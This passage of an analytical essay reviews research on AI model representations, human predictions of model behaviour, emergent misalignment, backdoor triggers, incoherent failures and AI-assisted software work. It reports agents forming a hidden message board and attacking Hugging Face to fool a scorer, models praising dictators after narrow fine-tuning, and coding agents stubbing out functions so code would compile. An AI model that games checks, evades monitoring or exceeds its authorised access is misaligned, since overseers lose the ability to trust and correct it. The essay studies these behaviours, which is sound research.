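Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and repeating the whole comparison many times. Any similarity that remains after shuffling is accidental. They took as the threshold τ the score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceeded, and rescaled the real score *s*:

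corrected score = (*s* − τ) ÷ (1 − τ), or zero if *s* is below τ.

With an invented score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.25, the corrected score is 0.15 ÷ 0.75 = 0.20.

When this was applied to 204 pairs of vision and language models, most of the trend disappeared on measures that compare the overall arrangement of all the examples. On the most common of these, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but on the measure based on neighbours it stayed near 0.85. Accidental agreement on neighbours is small and doesn't depend on width. With 1,024 examples, the expected overlap between unrelated models is 10 ÷ 1,023, or about 1%, so a score of 0.16 is well above chance.

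The networks therefore seem to agree increasingly about which things are close to each other, but not about how far apart they are. Two people might likewise agree that Oslo's neighbours are Stockholm and Copenhagen and still draw very different maps of Europe. Gröger and colleagues called this weaker claim the Aristotelian hypothesis, after Plato's student, and regarded it as a refinement of the original Platonic one. Full agreement would imply agreement about neighbours, but not vice versa. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that the Platonic claim is about the strongest kind of agreement, while the evidence for it came from agreement about neighbours, one of the weakest kinds.

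#### Agreement with what?

The correction removes accidental agreement but can't explain the agreement that remains. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that apparent alignment may partly reflect spurious correlations and needn't mean that the models have found a shared reality. People chose what to photograph and wrote the captions, so two models trained on this material could also agree because both absorbed human habits of noticing and describing. Those shared habits would make the models less alien too, but they would give no reason to expect agreement on subjects nobody has written about.

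Agreement between models does not guarantee agreement with people. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's internal activity predicted brain scans better after it was trained on human choices, which suggests some overlap between the model and the brain. But Gröger and colleagues note that the choice of similarity measure can change which models appear most brain-like. Pierucci and colleagues also observe that two models could converge on the same distinction even if no person could describe it.

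### Concepts without a human counterpart

Pierucci and colleagues' case for such "xeno-representations" rests partly on counting: a network's internal states can be divided in far more ways than anyone could describe. A small example shows what this does and doesn't prove. Take a layer of five units, each either on or off. It has 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 possible states, and there are

2<sup>32</sup> ≈ 4.3 billion

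ways of sorting those states into two groups. Each way is a possible distinction. But suppose that a unit in the next layer works in the usual simple way, by giving each input a weight, adding them up and switching on if the total is high enough. It can make only 94,572 of these distinctions, or about one in 45,000. Several units together can make others, but each extra unit has a cost, and training keeps only what improves the model's results.

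In a large model the difference is much greater. A layer of 4,000 values with 16 bits each has 2<sup>64,000</sup> possible states, and the number of ways to sort those states into two groups is 2 raised to the power 2<sup>64,000</sup>. A trillion 16-bit weights can be set in only 2<sup>16,000,000,000,000</sup> ways, so nearly all of these distinctions are impossible for any model of that size. The real question is whether the few distinctions a model does make have descriptions short enough for a person to grasp, which cannot be determined by counting.

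Pierucci and colleagues also cite theorems showing that transformers can approximate an enormous range of functions, which need not match human categories. These theorems have the same limitation, because they concern what some setting of the weights could do, not what training produces.

Their better arguments are about training. People sort the world according to human senses, but a network can learn from an electronic nose, whose gas sensors respond to chemicals quite differently from a human nose. The network may find useful groupings of smells that no language has a word for. Networks that learn to cooperate may also drift from human categories. In experiments that Pierucci and colleagues review, agents that had to exchange information developed codes that let them do their task almost perfectly but were hard for people to interpret. Other agents began with ordinary language and gradually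 departed from it when training rewarded only success at the task.

An unreadable code can still stand for a familiar concept, as when two agents call red squares "zib". A chemist who saw enough examples might come to understand even a smell category that has no name. It can also be hard to show that a pattern affects what the model does. Pierucci and colleagues cite work by Menon and others in which features that matched recognisable properties of the input had little effect on the model's computation.

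People can understand even the strangest structures that researchers have found so far, so these are not xeno-representations. Grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero's concepts, at least the ones that had passed the test of teachability. No school teaches the helix as a way of representing numbers, and nobody would have guessed it from a model's answers, but it can be described in a few lines of trigonometry.

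## Experiments on predicting what models will do

Anyone who gives a language model a task is predicting how it will behave, usually based on some picture of what the model is. They may think of it as something like a person, a character that a program has learned to play, or an alien with its own way of doing things. Researchers can test these pictures by asking people to predict a model's behaviour and checking their answers, or by training a model in an unusual way and seeing which picture fits the result.

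### Judging a model by one answer

When a colleague solves a hard physics problem, we assume they can also do long division. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people draw such conclusions about language models. They called the pattern the *human generalisation function*. It maps a question and the model's answer to a person's new estimate of how likely the model is to get another question right.

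They used an invented example to show why this matters. One model can do only arithmetic. A second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user soon finds out that the first model is good only for arithmetic, uses it only for that, and always gets correct answers. A user who has seen the second model do multivariable calculus trusts it with all three subjects and, if the questions are split evenly among them, gets wrong answers a third of the time. The second model is more capable but less safe to rely on, because users wouldn't expect it to fail at single-variable calculus.

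Vafa and colleagues measured the function with an online survey that used 16,347 questions from 79 tasks, ranging from school subjects to logic puzzles. Respondents estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. Most random pairs of questions changed nobody's mind, so later rounds concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to. The survey produced 18,972 judgements, which were predictable enough that BERT, a small language model trained on them, could tell a pair of questions that had changed people's minds from one that hadn't 81% of the time. BERT also predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

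Vafa and colleagues then used BERT in place of human respondents to score eight models. For each pair of questions the score was

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*),

where *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, *b* is the person's confidence in it, and α is the weight on distrusting wrong answers. With α = 1, users rely on the model whenever they think it is more likely right than wrong. With α = 99, they rely on it only when they are at least 99% sure. After rescaling, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight at α = 1, with 0.569, compared with 0.466 for a small model called Alpaca. At α = 99 it had the worst, with 0.379 to Alpaca's 0.392.

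That reversal is weaker evidence than it sounds. The gap is only 0.013, it depends on 500 sampled pairs and a program's imitation of human judgement, and the models are from 2023. But the mechanism isn't specific to GPT-4. Llama-2 70B, for example, correctly tracked which football player was in which position after a series of swaps, then failed at an almost identically worded problem. Anyone who had seen only the first answer would have trusted the model with the second problem. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) had already reported that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, and still expect this after seeing contrary evidence.

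### Predicting a machine by consulting oneself

Many decisions that people might delegate have no correct answer. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) tested whether people can predict what an AI would choose in such cases. In January 2025, 300 people in the United States made nine choices, such as how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger or how much to stake on a gamble. They then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on average on behalf of a user, and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the true figure.

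In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people had chosen than to what GPT-4o chose. Individual predictions also followed the predictor's own choices, so someone who had been generous tended to expect a generous AI. He and colleagues described the two errors with one equation:

expected AI choice = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + *r* × AI's bias.

The bias is the difference between the AI's choice and the average person's. A perfect predictor would have ρ = 0 and *r* = 1. To take invented numbers, suppose the average person gives away 30 tokens, the AI gives 50, and a user who would give 10 has ρ = 0.4 and *r* = 0.25. The user expects the AI to give

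0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 30 + 0.25 × 20 = 27 tokens,

a little over half of what it will really give.

Participants with more experience of AI did not predict it any better. In September 2025, He and colleagues asked another 300 people to predict the choices of other participants. These people projected their own preferences about as strongly as those predicting the AI, but their predictions were much more accurate, presumably because other people are similar to them. Projection is therefore a reasonable way to predict other people, but it leads to errors when people apply it to a machine.

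The equation also shows how a better-aligned AI could leave its users worse off. Suppose a person's rough default choice gives an average loss of 1, and studying the decision properly would take too much effort. The loss from delegating to an AI is the square of the AI's bias, but the person notices only half of that bias. An AI that is off by 2.1 seems to be off by 1.05, for a loss of about 1.1, so the person sticks with the default. Developers then reduce the bias to 1.9. The AI now seems to be off by 0.95, for a loss of about 0.9, so the person delegates the decision and actually loses 1.9² ≈ 3.6. Nobody has observed this outcome in practice, but it follows from the kind of misjudgement the experiment found.

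GPT-4o had to answer immediately, without written reasoning, and He and colleagues expected that newer models might behave more as people imagine. They thought people's tendency to project their own preferences onto an AI would be more persistent. If a generous user and a selfish user both expect the same AI to choose as they would, at least one of them is wrong, however good the AI is.

People do somewhat better when they predict a chatbot's character from a description. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), participants read the instructions that set up a chatbot and estimated how strongly it would show various traits. Their estimates correlated with measurements of the model's internal activity for all fifteen traits that could be analysed, but they expected more of the desirable traits and less flattery than the measurements showed.

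Models can make a similar mistake about people. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) found that people asking the same question expect different responses from an AI than from a person. But the models assumed that users wanted validation, as they might from a friend, which may be one reason chatbots flatter.

### Insecure code and admiration for dictators

The best-known result that experts failed to predict is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered it while studying something else. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the answer contains a security hole without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing about politics, ethics or AI.

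Betley and colleagues then asked the model open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. These included praise for dictators, dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers, and a copy trained on secure code gave almost none. On a broader set of questions that they had chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%, so the 20% figure overstates how often an ordinary user would have noticed something wrong.

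Before publishing, the team surveyed experts about what such training would do, and the actual result was highly unexpected. The survey is useful because almost any result seems obvious once someone has explained it.

Later work found the same effect in other models and with training data other than computer code. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews experiments in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports produced it in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Even an extremely small adjustment to the weights was enough to produce it. The effect differs from a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to comply with forbidden requests, because the altered model may still refuse a direct request for something harmful.

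#### Explaining it afterwards

The model came to act like a stock villain from human fiction. This would be baffling if a model were simply like a human employee, because a programmer whose boss pays for careless code doesn't begin to admire dictators. Thinking of the model as an alien wouldn't have predicted the result either, since an alien might just as well have become obsessed with prime numbers.

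The persona selection model explains why training on insecure code led to misalignment, since secretly sabotaging a user's code is evidence of a malicious character. A control experiment by Betley and colleagues fits this explanation well. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code to use in a class, the misalignment almost entirely disappeared, even though the code was the same.

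#### Predicting it beforehand

Marks and colleagues published their account a year after the result, so they did not risk a wrong prediction by explaining it. Two experiments from late 2025 come closer to testing a prediction made in advance, because their designs make sense only if one expects a model to work out which character it is playing.

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator in that film. Someone who knew the films and thought in terms of characters could have predicted this, but not from the training examples alone.

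The other experiment used the idea to reduce misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became misaligned in other ways. When they changed the training prompt to say that cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misalignment largely disappeared. If cheating is permitted, it no longer suggests a dishonest character. The class exercise in the original study had already given some evidence of this, so the prediction was not completely independent, but it held in a quite different kind of training.

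The persona account is much less specific about how often a model will misbehave and on which questions. A model that had become a villain would give villainous answers nearly every time, not one time in five. A mixture of characters could produce that rate, but we would then need to explain what determines which character appears.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that some of what shapes emergent misalignment is present before the harmful training begins. They recorded the original model's internal activity as it read each test question, and could use this to predict how well aligned its answers to the different questions would be after training. They also found that training shifted the model's activity in similar directions on the training prompts and the test questions. A single broad change affecting both, such as a change of character,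 would explain this, but other broad changes would produce the same pattern.

### A wrong goal or no goal at all

A model that does something nobody wanted may be pursuing a strange goal, or it may just be inconsistent. Running it again helps tell these apart, because a model with a stable goal should keep making the same kind of mistake. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein observed in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023) that the classic fear of a machine turning the world into paperclips assumes a "supercoherent" machine. People are often inconsistent and undermine their own plans, even though they are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet.

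He and others turned this into a measurement. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from run to run. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by error, the share of the error that comes from inconsistency.

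For example, suppose a coding agent attempts the same task many times, scoring 1 if its program passes a test and 0 if it fails. If a share *p* of the attempts pass, the error is 1 − *p*, the bias² is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*).

| Attempts that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

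An agent that always fails is perfectly coherent by this measure, and one that nearly always succeeds is very incoherent. With a single test, incoherence equals the pass rate.

#### Longer reasoning, less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues gave models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini the same tasks at least 30 times each. The tasks included science questions, software bugs and questions about AI safety. The more a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. When they asked Sonnet 4 an open-ended question about being disconnected, it answered differently almost every time.

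Harder questions take more reasoning, so the researchers checked whether difficulty explained the pattern by dividing the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The errors in the longer half were considerably less consistent. Accuracy was similar in both halves, so the arithmetic in the table can't explain the difference either.

The effect of a model's size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In another experiment, small transformers learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues took this to mean that the models learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

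Averaging several answers to the same question reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers but left bias unchanged. An agent that sends emails or deletes files can rarely use averaging, because it can't undo its actions and try again. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

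#### Objections

The blogger RobertM replied in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that this use of "incoherence" has little to do with the word's ordinary meaning. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent even though it would hardly ever fail, and a superintelligence that completely dominated humanity could get the same rating. RobertM also considered the results on model size mixed at best. Larger Gemma 3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on four of five groups of questions.

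In the discussion under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, members of the research team accepted part of the criticism. One wrote that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name, and another apologised for a hastily written blog summary, which the team then revised. They maintained that the finding about longer tasks was extremely robust. They also argued that companies work to reduce their models' total error rather than change its split between bias and variance, so greater skill needn't make the remaining errors more consistent.

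*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions even the comparison of longer and shorter attempts. For many questions, a long argument can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one. Longer attempts would then end in more varied answers because of the questions, whichever model was answering. This would weaken the claim about how models work, but someone who only wants to predict whether a long run would give the same answer again could still use the correlation.

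The conclusion about goals goes further than the tests can support. Most of them had a known right answer and gave a model little reason to pursue anything else. A model with a hidden aim might reveal it only in situations that offered a chance to pursue it. Hägele and colleagues warned that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting errors will be consistent, and could make up most of the errors that remain as models improve. Although the study is good evidence that long tasks go wrong in varied ways, it only weakly supports the idea that future systems won't have stable, unwanted goals.

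### How long do odd gaps last?

The second model in Vafa and colleagues' example had a gap no student would have. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) looked for real gaps of this kind and explained why exams can miss them. Examiners can test people with a few questions because people misunderstand in a few predictable ways. A student who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question exposes the mistake. The same exam is guaranteed to work for a model only if models misunderstand in the ways people do.

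"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. But when a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce an example that met given conditions or to edit one. GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't. When asked whether something was an example of a concept, the models were wrong about 27% of the time. The paper gives this failure rate as 55% because its scale counts pure guessing as 100%.

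The comparison may overstate human ability, since a correct definition doesn't guarantee skill in people either. Many students can define iambic pentameter but can't write a line of it. The models also date from early 2025 or earlier, and gaps can close quickly.

ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, provides the clearest record of how quickly. It puts the player in simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with people. Humans can solve every one of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation's results for the leading models were:

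| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The September figure is for the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games and is the same for every company's models. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Both runs used the same weights, so much of the remaining gap came from how the system kept track of what it had already seen.

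A low score shows what a system can't do yet. In March, language models scored half a percent on a test of learning the rules of an unfamiliar world by exploring it, but within six months the claim that they can't learn this way was untenable. Anyone who calls such a gap permanent needs a separate reason, such as a mathematical limit. Even a proven limit may apply only under certain conditions. For example, transformers can't solve some problems at once but can solve them by writing out the steps.

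The claim that models have odd gaps holds up better. In early 2026 some systems could write professional software but couldn't finish games that ordinary people found manageable, and anyone who assumed otherwise would have chosen the wrong tool. Closing this gap also doesn't guarantee that the next one will close as fast. Once a test is public, developers can work on the skills it requires, and no published score can show how a model would do on a kind of problem nobody has thought of.

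### How the three pictures compare

Assuming that a model is human-like gives a reasonable first guess about what it will say, since its answers often resemble human ones. The assumption is a poor guide to which abilities go together, and it becomes less accurate when the wording changes. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) compared the moral judgements of people and models on a set of scenarios, then reworded the scenarios and found that the models' answers no longer consistently matched people's. Centaur and Llama 3.1 70B came closer to people than the two OpenAI models in the test. Earlier agreement may partly reflect scenarios that were in the models' training data. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a review of 53 studies of simulated participants, only one of which had compared models with people on new scenarios.

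The persona picture has the best record on how training changes a model's character. It explains why a model trained on insecure code began to act like a villain, and people used it to design later experiments that worked. But it is little help in predicting ability. The idea of a helpful Assistant gives no reason to expect a failure to track football players, or a rise from 0.50% to 62.7% on a set of games. It also doesn't predict how consistent a model will be, because a character in a novel can be steady or erratic. Its supporters could test it more severely by publishing, before they train a model, which traits they expect to change and by how much.

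The idea of AI as an alien mind is useful mostly as a warning. Pachocki's claim that nobody can assume human-like generalisation fits the surprise of the surveyed experts, and the people who projected their own choices onto GPT-4o would have done better to take it seriously. The idea is nearly useless for making predictions, because an alien mind could do anything. More specific versions have not done much better. Emergent misalignment produced familiar human vices rather than incomprehensible goals, and the idea of concepts beyond human understanding has not yet led to a prediction that an experiment could refute.

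The most precise predictions in these experiments came from data, without any picture of a mind. BERT learned from thousands of judgements which answers would change people's expectations, and Zhang and colleagues used a model's own activity to predict where harmful training would do the most damage. These methods need measurements of the particular people or model, so they help least with a new system in an untested situation, where people rely on a picture of a mind instead.

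## Observations of systems at work

In real projects, slow disks, busy colleagues and required checks limit how much a fast model speeds up the whole job. But people rarely do the same project both with and without AI, so it is hard to tell what caused a result.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner used Claude in May 2026 to translate Bun, a program he created to run JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The translation covered all 535,496 lines of Zig and took 11 days. Zig requires programmers to release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so had made Bun leak memory and crash. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program runs.

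He organised the work in about 50 workflows. In a typical one, a copy of Claude did a task, two others looked for faults in the result, and a fourth made the corrections. Averaged over the whole project, this gives

535,496 ÷ 50 ÷ 11 ≈ 970 lines per workflow per day.

But the workflows didn't all run at the same time. At the peak there were four at once, with 16 copies of Claude in each, or 64 copies in all. If 64 copies had worked throughout, each would have accounted for

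535,496 ÷ 64 ÷ 11 ≈ 760 lines a day.

Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. With 250 working days, each would have translated about 710 lines a day. By this count, a copy of Claude did roughly as much in a day as an engineer. The project finished about 33 times sooner mainly because there were 64 copies instead of three engineers, and the copies worked nights and weekends. There were often fewer than 64 copies, so each was faster than this count suggests, but much of the gain still came from running them in parallel.

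Claude wrote 690 million tokens in the process:

690,000,000 ÷ 950,400 seconds ≈ 730 tokens per second.

The project's 64 copies together wrote about 700 tokens a second, slightly less than a single stream on OpenAI's Ultrafast service can write. Each copy averaged 11 tokens a second, well below the 50 or so of an ordinary service, probably because the copies also spent time reading code and waiting for other programs.

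More copies could not make the stages of the project overlap. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the first translation took about two days, and Sumner's log records about 758,000 added lines in the first nine hours. This code did not work yet, and the copies had to fix about 16,000 compiler errors before the program would start. They could not test it until then. Even if the first translation had taken no time, the project would still have lasted about nine days.

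Other delays had little to do with thinking. Two minutes into the main translation, copies of Claude began undoing each other's unfinished work, and Sumner had to forbid the commands that caused it. He had also forgotten to raise the speed limit on the machine's disk, so one slow text search could freeze the machine for minutes.

#### One engineer and a million new lines

The finished change added just over a million lines. Reading them at one line a second without a break would take 280 hours, longer than the whole project took. Sumner relied instead on Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million separate checks and work whatever language Bun is written in. He confirmed that the tests were really running, compared much of the new code with the original himself, and checked that the reviewing copies were catching real discrepancies.

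When he noticed a recurring fault, he changed the instructions and had Claude redo the work. For example, when he asked for code that would compile, some copies of Claude replaced the difficult functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify these workarounds. He then told the reviewing copies to reject any code that needed such a comment.

Sumner counted 19 known regressions, meaning things that worked in the old version but failed in the new one. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary step was inside a check that Rust leaves out of the finished product, so the program worked in the developers' test version but failed for some users.

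Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, and the estimate of a year is his own. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) provided some outside confirmation that the result works. He searched the copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on his computer and reported finding the names of 563 Rust source files from the new Bun. Anthropic says that its individual developers migrated ten code packages within a month, so the project was not unique, but the company has more reason to publicise its successes than its failures.

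Translation is also an unusually favourable case, because the old program defined what the new one should do and the tests could detect most departures from it. A team building something new has to decide what the program should do and write the tests as well.

### More code, not much more software

Sumner's case is one project by an exceptional engineer. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study combined public records with Microsoft's data on when developers began to use AI tools, and compared each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier.

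A developer records changes in batches called commits. A pull request asks colleagues to review changes and accept them into the project, and a release is a version issued to users. For developers who had adopted every kind of tool up to agents that work on their own, Demirer and colleagues estimated these effects:

| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
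| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Amdahl's law, which limits a job's overall speedup by the share of it that doesn't get faster, can illustrate the difference. If coding became 2.8 times faster and the rest of the work stayed the same, then

1 ÷ 1.3 = (1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ 2.8, so *p* ≈ 0.36.

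It is as if coding made up about 36% of the work behind a release. Even instant coding would then increase releases by only 56%, since 1 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 1.56.

Nobody measured this 36%, however, and using lines of code instead of commits gives 24%. The law is also about the time one fixed job takes, while Demirer and colleagues counted releases, which can vary in size. A developer with faster tools might put more into each release, or start experiments that are never released.

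Demirer and colleagues used a more flexible model, in which people can partly replace human effort with machine output. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that if human effort became 10% more expensive relative to machine output, developers would change the ratio of the two by only about 2.5%. Like Amdahl's law, the model implies that even unlimited automation of coding would bring a limited gain.

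New apps have become more common since mid-2025 on some of the largest marketplaces, especially Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them.

Developers in this kind of study may adopt a new tool just when they start a busy project, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. Demirer and colleagues matched developers on their activity in the previous 12 weeks and checked whether non-AI tools seemed to have the same effect. These steps make the problem less likely but can't rule it out. They also cite a 2025 randomised trial by Becker and others, in which AI tools made experienced developers 19% less productive. The tools have improved since then, but the trial is a reason not to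 assume that they raise productivity.

#### Who reviews the changes

Work is likely to pile up at human review, because a person has to understand each change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company that ordered its developers to double their output with AI. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

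The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were 310 afterwards, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99. People also approved about twice as many changes without comment. Human reviewers did not get faster, and the company kept up mainly by letting more pull requests skip human review.

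This is one company under an unusual order, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found something similar in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Among developers who ran fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, to below 30%. Their rate was already low before the agents, so part of the difference comes from who these developers are.

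Automated review doesn't seem to have removed the pressure on developers. In a survey, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that developers who used AI reviewers had just as much trouble keeping up as those who didn't. Perhaps the busiest developers were the most likely to adopt AI reviewers, which would hide a benefit. One company, StrongDM, forbids human review of its agents' code.

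### Three agent workdays for every human one

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the same change inside a company that builds the models. By mid-August 2026, the company's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The ratio also includes the hours agents spend on dead ends.

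The agents still needed help. A human intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI system to classify the tasks and left out those with an uncertain outcome, so the figure is approximate. It also doesn't distinguish a one-line reminder from an hour of correction. But even a reminder requires somebody to know what the agent is doing, which is harder for a researcher running four or more agents at once.

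OpenAI warned against reading its figures as a measure of progress. Researchers ran more experiments than before, but they also had much more computing power. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expected the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottleneck, in line with Amdahl's law.

### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

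In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer security exercises. It intended to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, and around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported what they learned about the incident in six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work at METR. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

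The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, or one every six or seven seconds. One agent acted as the main coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Other agents passed on parts of their assignments. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator. The agents adopted signals such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with one another, but they still duplicated work and sometimes came into conflict.

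Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own test results but give the other agents useful information. Wijk and colleagues judged that the group achieved more than a single agent of similar ability could have, even over a long run. This is plausible, but nobody ran the same agents without a message board for comparison.

The agents' weights were fixed, so they could share what they found only in writing, but hundreds of them could read the same message within hours. While the attack was growing, 533 agents were active on the board, and more than 90% of them soon joined the attack.

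#### What the agents were after

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its exercises cannot be solved in the intended way. Agents given impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they could produce the answers the test expected. But they believed an automatic scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any answer they got by cheating. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

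The evidence for this motive comes from the agents' messages and chains of thought, which may be incomplete. Many agents acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds but wrote that it would help the others. Training is one possible explanation for both the cheating and the cooperation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting flaws in their environment, and a researcher told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some cases.

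The incident can't show how often agents would behave like this elsewhere. These agents had unusually large budgets and impossible tasks, and OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products.

#### How long people took to notice

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, and Axios give the main dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
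|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about such a board, and staff let the evaluation continue |
| 8 July | The main part of the attack begins |
| 11 to 13 July | The attack reaches its peak |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe |
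| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises another alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were responsible |

OpenAI identified the attackers nine days after the peak began. At 50 tokens a second, a single agent can write 39 million tokens in that time, about as much text as 50 copies of *War and Peace*.

Slow reading explains only part of the delay. Staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier and decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. A faster alert would have made little difference if they had judged it the same way. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion sooner. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it said it had detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI.

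### Checking work that nobody has time to read

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done, many of them several million tokens long. Even if each were only one million tokens long, an average reader would need almost eight years without sleep to read them all. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol agents read the records, at a cost of about $400,000, and checked samples of the results by hand.

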